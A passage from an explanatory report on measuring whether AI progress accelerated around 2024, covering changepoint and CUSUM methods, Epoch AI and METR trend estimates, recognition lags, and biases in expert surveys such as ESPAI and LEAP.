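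Econometricians have a more general solution. In the 1990s, Donald Andrews worked out how the largest F is distributed when there is no break and the date to test is unknown, and he published stricter critical values. His values are approximations for long series, so resampling is safer with 17 models. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breaks. *LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection* (2026) describes software based on their procedure. For each possible number of breaks, the software finds the dates that minimize the total squared error, with at least 15% of the observations in every segment. It then adds breaks until another one no longer improves the fit significantly. However, it takes its critical values from the ordinary F distribution, and these are too lenient when the dates are chosen to fit the data. It is worth checking which critical values such a package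 uses before relying on its results.

### Penalizing complexity and testing predictions

Another approach is to penalize each model for its complexity. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a penalty of ln(n) per parameter to a measure of misfit, where n is the number of data points, and favors the model with the lowest total. In Epoch AI's analysis of 17 record-setters, the straight line has two parameters and the bent line has four: a starting level, two slopes and the date of the bend. The bend reduced the misfit by about 9, while the two extra parameters added 2 × ln(17), or 5.7, to the penalty, so the total fell from 50.4 to 47.0.

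Epoch AI converts that difference into odds of 5.7 to 1 in favour of the bend, for someone who considered both models equally likely beforehand. The model with the bend also scored better in about 80% of the resampled datasets. This evidence is decent but not overwhelming, and it may be somewhat overstated, because the penalty treats the break date as an ordinary parameter even though the computer tried 5,000 values for it.

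BIC only ranks the models the analyst includes. A line with a bend can beat a straight line just because the true trend is a smooth curve, and the December analysis did not test a smooth curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) later compared eight shapes, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. The researchers fitted each shape to the early data, predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. A shape that fits noise will predict new data poorly. Several accelerating shapes predicted about equally well, so the test could support an acceleration but could not show whether it was sudden or gradual.

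Too little data can also hide a change of pace. Epoch AI found no acceleration in an index built from WeirdML, a machine-learning test, but only about a year of the scores came from before reasoning models appeared. The result is weak evidence of a steady pace because the earlier trend is so short.

### Monitoring as scores arrive

All these methods look back over a finished dataset. Rerunning them after every release creates another search problem, because each rerun could raise a false alarm. Factories had the same problem when monitoring production, and one of their solutions is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which adds up deviations too small to be convincing individually. In an example from the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, the sum stays near zero while the process averages 50, then climbs once the average rises.

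JMP's *Statistical Details for CUSUM Control Charts* describes a one-sided version, for detecting increases only. In its common form, the steps are:

1. Express each new observation as a deviation z from its expected value, in standard errors.
2. Subtract a small allowance k, so that ordinary noise tends to cancel out.
3. Add the result to the running sum S. If the sum becomes negative, reset it to zero.
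4. Raise an alarm when S exceeds a limit h.

The new S is max(0, old S + z − k). The table applies this formula to the opening example, with a frontier model every two months, a standard error of 1.8 points and k set at 0.5. Every model in the table lands exactly on the new trend, which makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

| Months after the change | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
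| Points above the old trend | 1.17 | 2.33 | 3.50 | 4.67 | 5.83 |
| Deviation z, in standard errors | 0.65 | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.59 | 3.24 |
| Running sum S | 0.15 | 0.95 | 2.39 | 4.48 | 7.22 |

With the limit h set at 4, the alarm comes after eight months, compared with ten when h is 5. SigmaXL's *Tabular CUSUM* notes that the lower limit is faster but produces more false alarms. The standard summary of this trade-off is the average run length, which is the average number of observations before an alarm (iTeh Standards, *Control charts*). It should be long when nothing has changed and short when something has.

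CUSUM suits a factory better than an AI index. A factory has a target value and thousands of measurements, whereas the expected score of the next frontier model comes from extending an estimated trend line. If the true pace were a steady 9 points a year and the analyst had estimated 8, later models would tend to score above the line by a growing margin. After about eleven months, the average deviation would exceed the allowance, and the sum would rise towards an alarm even though the pace had not changed. Re-estimating the old trend regularly would reduce this error, but the new estimates would also include part of any real shift, making it harder to detect.

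### What simulated histories show

Because there are so few real speed-ups to study, Ho and colleagues simulated them. In their simulations, model capability rose at a steady rate until a set date and then at a multiple of that rate, while benchmark difficulty kept rising at the original rate. In their example, 600 models appeared at random dates over ten years, alongside 30 benchmarks. They tested each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and dropped scores below 5% or above 95%. They then estimated capabilities from the scores alone, as an analyst would, using the index formula. Finally, they fitted a line with one bend to the frontier models and applied the slope-ratio rule.

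They made the pace two, four or eight times faster, and varied the noise from half to four times a baseline level. In some runs every model accelerated, and in others only 25% did. (An appendix gives 10% for this narrower case.)

With baseline noise and every model accelerating, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from the lowest to the highest level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average, close to the fourfold increase that the simple slope calculation gives for eight times the noise. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when a quarter did.

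The slope calculation implies that an eightfold acceleration should be detected much sooner than a doubling, but in the simulations it was detected only slightly sooner. Ho and colleagues don't explain why. One possibility is that models improved faster while benchmarks kept getting harder at the old pace, so many scores exceeded 95% and dropped out of the data.

In histories without any acceleration, the false alarm rate averages 38% but ranges from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. The researchers don't publish a breakdown, so a user can't tell which rate applies to a particular situation. They recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate and combining it with other evidence.

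The method's false alarms help explain its speed. It detected the change in two to three months, whereas in the opening example respectable evidence took about six months at the earliest. One reason is that the simulated change was larger. A doubling from 0.55 units a year opens a gap of about 3.3 ECI points in three months, against 1.75 in the example. But the slope-ratio rule also doesn't require the estimate to be well supported. A short, noisy segment at the end of the data can easily have twice the slope of the segment before it, and the rule then raises an alarm whether or not the pace has changed. A stricter rule would raise fewer false alarms but take longer, so the two-to-three-month figure means little without the 38% figure for false alarms.

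The simulated world is also kinder than the real one in several respects:

- The acceleration is one sharp break, which is exactly what the fitted line assumes. In its own summary of the work, Epoch AI says that real accelerations may be more continuous and need other methods. A gradual speed-up opens a smaller gap in its first months.
- Benchmarks become harder at a steady rate. In reality, developers may publish several difficult tests in one season and few in the next.
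- Chance decides which benchmarks each model takes. Real developers can choose which results to report.
- Each model has a single capability, and the noise follows a normal distribution. Ho and colleagues checked the second assumption against their real data. One statistical test was consistent with it and three rejected it.
- Scores are available as soon as a model appears, so the two to three months exclude the time that testing and publication take.

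In Ho and colleagues' example, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 capability units, or about 1.2 ECI points. But measurement error alone is about 1.8 points for today's leading models, so the two-to-three-month figure is best read as the method's performance in good conditions. They call their detection method ad hoc and suggest that techniques from time-series analysis and sequential testing could make it more reliable.

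### Data choices that imitate an acceleration

A statistical test can rule out chance and still mislead, because the way analysts assemble the data can distort the trend. Release timing is one source of distortion. Suppose capability inside the laboratories rises steadily by one point a month. If a new frontier model comes out every six months, the best public model is on average three months behind. If releases become monthly, it is on average only half a month behind. The switch therefore adds an extra 2.5 points to the average level of the best public model, although research has not sped up. That is more than the gap that opened over three months in the first example, where the pace nearly doubled.

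Epoch AI warns about this effect and checked for it by preparing its data in four ways. One version used only record-setting models, and another used the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A third carried the best score forward day by day, and a fourth drew straight lines between records so that frequent releases would not look like faster progress. All four led to the same broad conclusions. This check doesn't detect changes in how long companies hold back finished models. If developers cut that delay from six months to three, an extra three months of progress becomes public during the transition, and only internal dates would show why.

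Using only record-setting models adds a bias, because a model can set a record through real ability or through a lucky error in its score. A single frontier model's score is as likely to be too low as too high, but if five equally capable models compete and each score has an independent standard error of 1.8 points, the highest score will be 2.1 points too high on average. More competition at the frontier therefore raises the record line even if the best models are no better.

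Tracking only record scores also hides slowdowns. In Epoch AI's September data, Claude Fable 5 had held the record since 9 June with 162.5 points. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came within 1.5 points of it in July, and by mid-August the trend line had reached 164.5. A two-month pause is well within normal variation. But a series of records has no points from those months, so the fitted line would look the same whether the next record-setting model was one week or ten weeks away.

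New benchmarks can change both ends of the trend. Ho and colleagues think their index overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models have done well on them yet. A model that gets a low score on such a test may still get too much credit for it. Since the newest models are the ones that take the newest tests, the error could look like a speed-up at the end of the series and shrink as more results arrive.

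Later revisions to scores can be large enough to affect estimates of the pace of progress. In the scores Epoch AI used for its analysis up to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0. In its September 2026 data, GPT-5.2 is slightly ahead, by 153.3 to 153.1. Part of the difference may arise because the earlier analysis included older models. Still, GPT-5.2 gained more than two points on Gemini 3 Pro without any change to the model, which is more than a near-doubling of the pace would add in three months.

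## When was the speed-up of 2024 noticed?

Researchers published the first sign of the 2024 speed-up in March 2025 and the first firm estimate in December 2025. The recognition lag could be between five and 21 months, depending on which publication counts as noticing the speed-up and on when it began, which is still uncertain.

### A hedged remark in March 2025

METR announced its time-horizon results on 19 March 2025 in a paper and a post, both titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The abstract gives a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and adds that the trend "may have accelerated in 2024". OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet were both above the long-run trend line. The researchers found the gap hard to distinguish from noise, although it persisted when they changed the scoring method.

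The researchers had seen a faster trend earlier in the project. Among nine models from 2023 and 2024, horizons doubled about every six months, but among the 2024 models alone they doubled about every three. With only two models from 2023, the researchers didn't trust either trend enough to extrapolate it, so they extended the data backwards, writing 66 very short tasks to measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The trend across all six years had a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% interval from 171 to 249. This was a sensible way to estimate the long-run average, but fitting one line to six years of data makes a recent change of pace look like a few points scattered above the trend.

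On the full set of tasks, the 2024 models had a doubling time of 104 days, about half the long-run figure. On SWE-bench Verified, the coding test, it was about 70 days. METR discounted that result because the people who estimated the task times set them too low for the easiest tasks, which makes the weaker, earlier models look worse than they were and the trend look steeper. In its post *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR also calculated that if the trend in the 2024 and 2025 data alone continued, AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks about 2.5 years sooner.

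METR therefore had a good estimate of the new pace in March 2025. Ten months later, with many more models but the same tasks, it estimated a doubling time of 109 days for the period since 2024. The researchers lacked confidence in their March estimate, however. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a later conference version, includes o3, from April 2025, but still says only that progress "may have accelerated since 2024".

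### Firmer estimates in the following winter

Ho and colleagues built the first detector for such a change, but it would not have raised an alarm. On real data up to 17 November 2025, they found a break in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 capability units a year. Their threshold required the slope to double to 0.704, so it fell about 2% short. The detector had nineteen months of data after the break, whereas in their simulations it usually caught a doubling within three months. Adding newer models might not have helped, because Epoch AI's next estimate, which includes Gemini 3 Pro, produced a slightly lower ratio between the two slopes.

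That estimate appeared on 23 December 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI used the bent-line method described in the previous section to date the break to 8 April 2024. The best score on its index rose by 8.3 points a year before the break (90% interval 6 to 11) and by 15.5 after it (13 to 18). Epoch AI calls this a 90% acceleration, though the slopes as later corrected give 85%. The two intervals don't overlap, which is good evidence that the pace changed. Epoch AI also found a smaller acceleration of 40% in METR's time horizons, beginning in October 2024.

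Some of the older scores used to estimate these slopes are unreliable. Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 to get a longer baseline, but it warned its newsletter readers to treat values before 2023 with caution. It reports that leaving out the pre-2023 models does not substantially change its conclusions.

On 29 January 2026, METR published new horizons for 14 models, using its enlarged set of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). New models contributed little to this change. It came mostly from revised estimates of old ones, as two models show:

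| | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Growth | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 5.4 minutes | 138 minutes | 26-fold | 188 days |
| Enlarged set | 3.5 minutes | 214 minutes | 61-fold | 148 days |

METR thinks the added tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the original ones, so the two sets may measure slightly different trends. It also found that the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but that comparison reuses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The 89-day figure is probably a few days too short, because it predates the correction to METR's fitting procedure. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) dates that correction to 3 March.

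### The recognition lags

The table gives the lag in months from each of Epoch AI's two estimated break dates, taking the second as mid-October.

| Publication | Date | Since April 2024 | Since October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's remark | 19 March 2025 | 11 | 5 |
| Epoch AI's estimate | 23 December 2025 | 21 | 14 |
| METR's revised horizons | 29 January 2026 | 22 | 15 |
| Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves | 16 April 2026 | 24 | 18 |

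These figures are less exact than they look. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date of the break in its own index runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so its December 2025 estimate could have come anywhere from 16 to 33 months after the break.

It is also unclear when METR recognized the change. In January 2026 it published a doubling time for recent models that was less than half the long-run figure, but in the same post it described growth over 2025 as consistent with historical trends. At least one forecaster, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, responded by assuming a rate between the long-run and recent ones.

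Epoch AI's December 2025 scores suggest that an analyst could have spotted the speed-up sooner. GPT-4 Turbo scored 127.3 in April 2024. At the old pace of 8.3 points a year, the record would have reached about 133 by 17 December 2024, when OpenAI released the full version of o1. But o1 scored 142.3, and the bottom of its 90% interval, 139.9, was also far above the 133 expected at the old pace. One model's score can't show whether the pace had changed or capability had made a one-off jump, but it would have justified a closer look a year before Epoch AI's estimate.

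This reconstruction uses scores that nobody had in December 2024. In a similar exercise, Ho and colleagues extended the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024 and found that the forecast fell slightly short of the following year's models. They call this date maximally pessimistic because it came just before the first reasoning models. All the models that set records after that date were reasoning models.

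### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

The December estimate compared a bent line only with a straight one. On 16 April 2026, Epoch AI published a broader test, using four measures of capability:

- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, from the revised data
- an index of mathematical ability, built from answers to individual questions in tests such as FrontierMath and a mock version of the AIME, an American school competition
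- an index built in a similar way from WeirdML V2, the set of unusual machine-learning problems

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, t is time in years and the other letters are constants that the computer estimates.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Can jump and change |
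| Piecewise line | A line with one bend, if BIC favours it | Changes once, or not at all |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises in proportion to itself |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

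The researchers judged the curves with expanding-window cross-validation, the predictive test outlined in the previous section. It imitates a forecaster who updates after every release. For the ECI, the first window of data ended in June 2024.

Suppose two models appear in the six months after a window closes and score 143 and 147. If a straight line predicted 141 and 143, its errors are 2 and 4. Squaring these errors, averaging them and taking the square root gives 3.2. An accelerating curve that predicted 142 and 146 has an error of 1 by the same measure. The researchers calculated this figure for the next release alone and for periods of three, six, nine and twelve months. They had decided in advance to use six months as the main test, because a longer period would leave too little data to check against.

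On three of the four measures, accelerating curves predicted better than a single straight line. Fitting reasoning and non-reasoning models separately predicted best overall. In those fits, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

To test this ranking, the researchers removed one observation at a time or, for daily data, a block of 10%. They counted a curve as a close competitor if it ranked above the overall best curve in at least 5% of these trials. Several accelerating curves met this threshold on each measure, so the growth rate remains uncertain.

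On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests that this could be because the test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no access to external tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. The other possible explanation is the lack of early data. The first window for this measure also closed in January 2025, four months after those models arrived, so no curve had to predict across the change.

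Cross-validation can't correct for hindsight in the choice of curves. The reasoning split was on the list because the researchers knew by 2026 that reasoning models had mattered. No forecaster in June 2024 would have drawn a separate line for a kind of model that had not been released. The study is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but weak evidence of how well anyone could have predicted it.

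### Did reasoning models cause it?

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. That was five months after Epoch AI's estimated date for the break and 24 days after the end of the estimate's 90% interval. If the estimate is right, something other than the release of these models must have started the speed-up.

There are two reasons to suspect that the date is too early. The first is that the December method required its two segments to meet, so it could only represent a sudden jump by bending early. In the September 2026 data, Epoch AI fits one line to reasoning models, rising by 14 points a year, and another to non-reasoning models, rising by 6. The reasoning line was already 4.7 points higher on the day o1-preview came out, and the two lines cross in early February 2024 if extended backwards. A bent line could therefore put the break in the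 spring even if nothing had changed until September 2024.

The second reason is a probable dating error. The December data had one entry for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024, with a score of 132.3, four points above the previous record. The newer data list a May version, which scores 127.2 and was not a record, and a late-September version, which scores 132.7. The high score in the December data probably belongs to the later version. If so, the fit placed a four-point rise four months too early.

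Even so, non-reasoning models also seem to have sped up before September. In Epoch AI's newer data, their best score rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Over the following year it rose by 11.1 points, almost as fast as the line for reasoning models. The line of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models is therefore an average of a year with almost no progress and a year of fast progress. Time horizons rose early too. In METR's original data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model from June 2024, had a horizon of 19 minutes, more than twice the previous best.

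The flat year may be partly due to an error in GPT-4's score. A June 2023 version of the model scored about four points lower than the March version. If the March score was too high by that amount, the first year's gain was closer to 4.6 points, still less than half of the next year's.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for successful attempts, could explain both the early rise and the later one. Developers may have been using more of it before they released anything called a reasoning model. Epoch AI lists heavier use of reinforcement learning among several changes that happened within a few months of each other, including more computing power per answer and models that write out their reasoning, but doesn't claim to separate their effects. That would be difficult with its data, because its newer analysis classes every model after February 2025 as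 a reasoning model, so the trend line for reasoning models also includes the effects of anything else that changed.

Ge and colleagues, who date the slowdown in base models to 21 November 2024, expected overall progress to level off without another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, which would make the speed-up temporary. But Epoch AI's thirteen record-setting reasoning models, from September 2024 to June 2026, follow a straight line closely with no sign of levelling off, so the faster pace has lasted 21 months so far.

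### How independent is the evidence?

Three measures showed an acceleration, but they overlap. FrontierMath scores count towards both the ECI and the mathematics index. All three measures draw on many of the same models and lean towards mathematics and code. Computers can check answers in both fields, which makes these fields well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in skills that are harder to check.

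A measurement artefact could also produce some of the agreement, but it is reassuring that the two main measures have different known weaknesses. Fithian's analysis implies that METR's scale probably exaggerates the progress of 2023 and 2024. This problem doesn't affect the ECI, which doesn't use human task times. The ECI tends to overrate the newest benchmarks, but that doesn't affect METR's measure.

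The amount of computing per answer is a more plausible common factor. GPT-4o answered almost immediately, whereas the scores for later models often come from expensive settings. In Epoch AI's December table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet can use up to 64,000 tokens (short pieces of text) for reasoning, and GPT-5.2 runs at its highest level of effort. The gain from this extra computing is real progress in what AI can do at any price, but the trends overstate the speed-up at a fixed cost per answer. Neither measure adjusts for the extra computing.

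The two measures also differ in ways that would matter to a forecaster. Epoch AI estimates that progress accelerated by 85% on one and 40% on the other, and that the accelerations began six months apart. Repeating the analysis may remove some of that difference, because METR has since revised its horizons and Epoch AI changed the statistical model behind its index on 4 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

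## How are experts asked about AI progress, and what errors does the asking add?

People who build AI models may notice a change of pace early, so surveying them could give earlier warning than a trend line. But the result also depends on whom the researchers ask, how they word the questions and how they combine the answers. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) surveys many published researchers at intervals of a year or more, while the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) questions a standing panel every month.

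### A large survey of published researchers

The research group AI Impacts ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It kept the questions nearly identical across the first three rounds (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023), so answers are easier to compare over time.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues describe the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They looked up everyone who had published in the previous year at five major AI conferences or in one journal, and wrote to about 20,000 email addresses. A pilot had shown that payment raised the response rate, so they offered everyone $50. They received 2,778 responses, from 15% of the working addresses. The 2022 round, which covered only two conferences, had 738 participants.

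To keep the survey short, the researchers gave each person a random subset of the questions. Some questions covered 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website, and each task received about 250 estimates. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it in less than a year, even if the laboratory chose not to.

The best-known results come from two broader questions. One was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other was when the same would be true of every occupation. The table shows the year by which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance. The first three rows come from the journal version of the paper, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in October 2025, and the last comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian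 news report.

| Survey | Every task | Years away | Every occupation | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

### A panel that answers every month

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a white paper from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes the institute's monthly LEAP surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of the first results, the public group began with around 1,400 especially engaged people.

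LEAP also surveys superforecasters, generalists with an unusually accurate record on past questions. The term comes from forecasting tournaments that US intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011, where the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues used it for the top 2% of participants. Superforecasters may know little about AI, while many AI researchers know the field but not how to forecast.

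People with different kinds of expertise can give different answers about the pace of AI progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which participants estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%. A survey's result can therefore change with the mix of respondents, even if nobody changes their mind.

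Many LEAP questions have answers that someone can look up later. In the first waves, experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in November 2024. Portfolio reports that the public's median forecast was 10%, and that the public expected less progress than experts on 71% of the forecasts.

A standing panel is well suited to detecting a change of opinion because it compares each person's answers with their own earlier ones. If people's answers to the same question in two rounds have a correlation of 0.8, a panel of 300 measures the average change as precisely as two fresh samples of 1,500 people each. But panelists may remember their last answer and stay close to it, which would hide some of the change.

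### From individual answers to one date

AI Impacts asks its timing questions in two ways. Half of the respondents receive *fixed-probability* questions: in how many years will there be a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that the milestone is feasible? The other half receive *fixed-year* questions, which ask for the probability that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. (For the question about every task, the last period is 40 years. That was a mistake in an early survey, and the researchers kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable.)

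Either way, each person supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers clean the data, for example by changing "2033" to 10 years when someone typed a date instead of a number of years. They then fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, average the curves' probabilities for every year, and report the year in which the average reaches 50%.

The curve is a gamma distribution, which has only two adjustable numbers and so can't always pass through three points. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found that the bad fits often matched two points and missed the third. One person had given a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. When he replaced the gamma with curves that match all three points exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed.

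Choosing how to combine the curves is harder. The invented example below gives the percent chance that each of three experts assigns to a milestone being reached by a given year.

| | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 | 2070 | 2090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 60 | 90 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Expert B | 2 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Expert C | 1 | 5 | 22 | 36 | 49 | 62 |
| Mean | 21 | 35 | 50 | 62 | 73 | 84 |
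| Median | 2 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |

The headline date is 2050 using the mean and 2060 using the median. Suppose A had agreed with B until last month and then became convinced that the milestone was close. The mean would have moved from about 2063 to 2050, while the median would have stayed at 2060. If a few well-informed people notice a change of pace first, the median won't reflect it until many others follow. The mean moves sooner, but it also moves when a few people are wrong.

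Averaging the years themselves doesn't work because some respondents wrote "never", which Grace and colleagues recorded as 100 million years. One such answer among a thousand adds 100,000 years to the mean. Even for the 50% question about every task, the mean answer was 1,310 years and the median was 20.

In the real data, the mean and the median gave similar 50% dates for each of the two broad questions. They differed more at the ends, where the median gave lower probabilities for early years and higher ones for late years, making its forecast narrower. Adamczewski prefers the median but has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

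His more consequential change was to combine the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The original method, applied to tasks alone, gave 2031, 2047 and 2110 for the same probabilities. He had also looked at 20 articles that cited the survey. Seven reported at least one of the two dates, and six of those mentioned only the date for tasks. A combined figure makes it harder to pick the more convenient result, but it averages two answers that most readers would want to see side by side.

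### Sampling error is small

Sampling error is the uncertainty that comes from surveying one set of people instead of another equally suitable set. In the 2023 survey, roughly 850 people estimated the chance that machines would outperform humans at every task within 20 years. The mean was about 35%, and the middle 70% of the answers ran from 4% to 75%. With that spread and number of respondents, the standard error of the mean is little more than one percentage point.

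Published charts of the survey show this error as a narrow band around the average curve. Adamczewski warns that casual readers could mistake the band for the range of expert opinion. A band containing 95% of individual forecasts would cover almost the whole chart.

Bias, unlike random error, pushes the answers in one direction, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it. If AI Impacts had surveyed four times as many people in 2023, the standard error would have halved, but the 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations would have remained.

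### The same event, 69 years apart

That gap is surprising because an occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every job, or be close to it. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the difference, but they suggest several possibilities:

- Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
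- The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Respondents also had to name a job that might be among the last to go, and thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious.
- Some people may have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or may have answered when employers would adopt the machines, although the question asked what would be feasible.

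Answers also depend on whether the survey asks for a year or a probability. In the 2023 survey, respondents asked for a year put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, against 34 years for those asked for a probability. The raw answers about occupations are even further apart. The median respondent asked for a year put a 50% chance 70 years away, while the median respondent asked for a probability gave only 10% for the next 50 years. The survey assigned the versions at random, so a difference between the two groups can't explain gaps of this size. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, and AI Impacts gives them equal weight.

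Small changes in wording can produce inconsistent answers. Grace and colleagues asked one group for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. They asked another group for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. The second probability should be no higher than the first, because inability to control AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause that outcome.

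These effects make it hard to take any single date literally, but they distort comparisons between rounds less, provided that the wording stays the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations 48 years earlier, but as a share of the time remaining, the falls were similar, at 37% and 35%. From 2023 to 2024, they were 25% and 20%. The two questions thus produced different dates, but the dates moved in the same direction and by roughly the same proportion. Between 2016 and 2022, however, the date for tasks moved one year earlier and the date for occupations 28 years later, so a survey with only one of these questions could have given the wrong impression.

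### Who is missing

ESPAI's response rate was 15%, so the people who answered could differ from those who didn't. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in her *FAQ* on its methodology (2025) that this bias is small. She notes that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Another survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 4%.

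Grace also compared response rates between groups. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely to respond as the average person, and they expected machines to outperform humans at every task about 11 years sooner than others did. If they made up 40% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted, they would make up about 34% of the respondents, and correcting the imbalance would move an average date by only about eight months, far less than the framing effects do. But such a correction works only for characteristics that the surveyors can look up, and most of Grace's other evidence concerns answers about extinction, not dates.

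The way ESPAI selects people to invite creates a more serious gap for early warning. It finds them through their publications, and frontier companies now publish less at the venues it uses. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the 2024 round think it probably under-represents those companies' staff. Even with a perfect response rate, the survey could therefore miss the people most likely to notice a shift early.

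### Anchors and straight lines

People who estimate an unfamiliar quantity tend to start from a number they have just seen and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of some unlikely events as examples.

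Current benchmark scores could act as anchors too. A forecaster who reads that the best model scores 40% may think first of 45% or 50% for next year, even if scores have been rising by 20 points a year. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. ESPAI can't be used to test it because its milestones are things machines either can or can't do, not scores. Researchers could test it by showing half of a panel only the latest score and the other half the scores from the past two years. If the second group forecast faster progress, the choice of background information would be contributing to the error.

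A related mistake is to extend a curve as though it were a straight line. Suppose a model's time horizon has risen from one hour to two in four months. Someone who adds an hour every four months will expect five hours a year later, whereas continued doubling would give 16 hours. In experiments since the 1970s, people who continued exponential series by intuition have usually guessed too low.

The direction of the error depends on the scale. On the S-shaped benchmark in the first section, a forecaster who saw scores of 5% and 12% and expected the same gain again would predict 19%, but the next score was 27%. After scores of 50% and 73%, the same forecaster would predict 96%, but the next score was 88%. Forecasts that are too low in the lower half of a benchmark and too high in the upper half may therefore come from the same habit, and may not show whether the forecaster is generally pessimistic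 about AI.

Some ESPAI answers suggest that experts don't fully build acceleration into their forecasts. In 2023, 60% of respondents said their area of AI had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it, while 17% said the first half. Respondents also estimated how far their area had moved toward human-level performance since they joined it. When Grace and colleagues extended those estimates at a constant rate, the median area reached human level in 19 years. Allowing for the acceleration that most respondents reported would shorten that, yet respondents' direct forecast for AI being able to do every task was 24 years. Both forecasts can be right, because AI can't do every task until the slowest area reaches human level. The gap is still a reason to ask about recent progress and future dates in the same survey, and to check whether people's answers are consistent.

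Round numbers may also delay the point at which a survey shows a change in pace. The median answers to the fixed-probability question about every task were 5, 20 and 50 years. Someone who thinks in such steps may keep answering "20 years" through several months of faster progress and then switch to 10 or 15.

### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

One LEAP question described several scenarios for AI in 2030, including one of "rapid" progress. No statistic could show which scenario had come true, so the organizers asked each panelist to predict what share of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality. The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid scenario.

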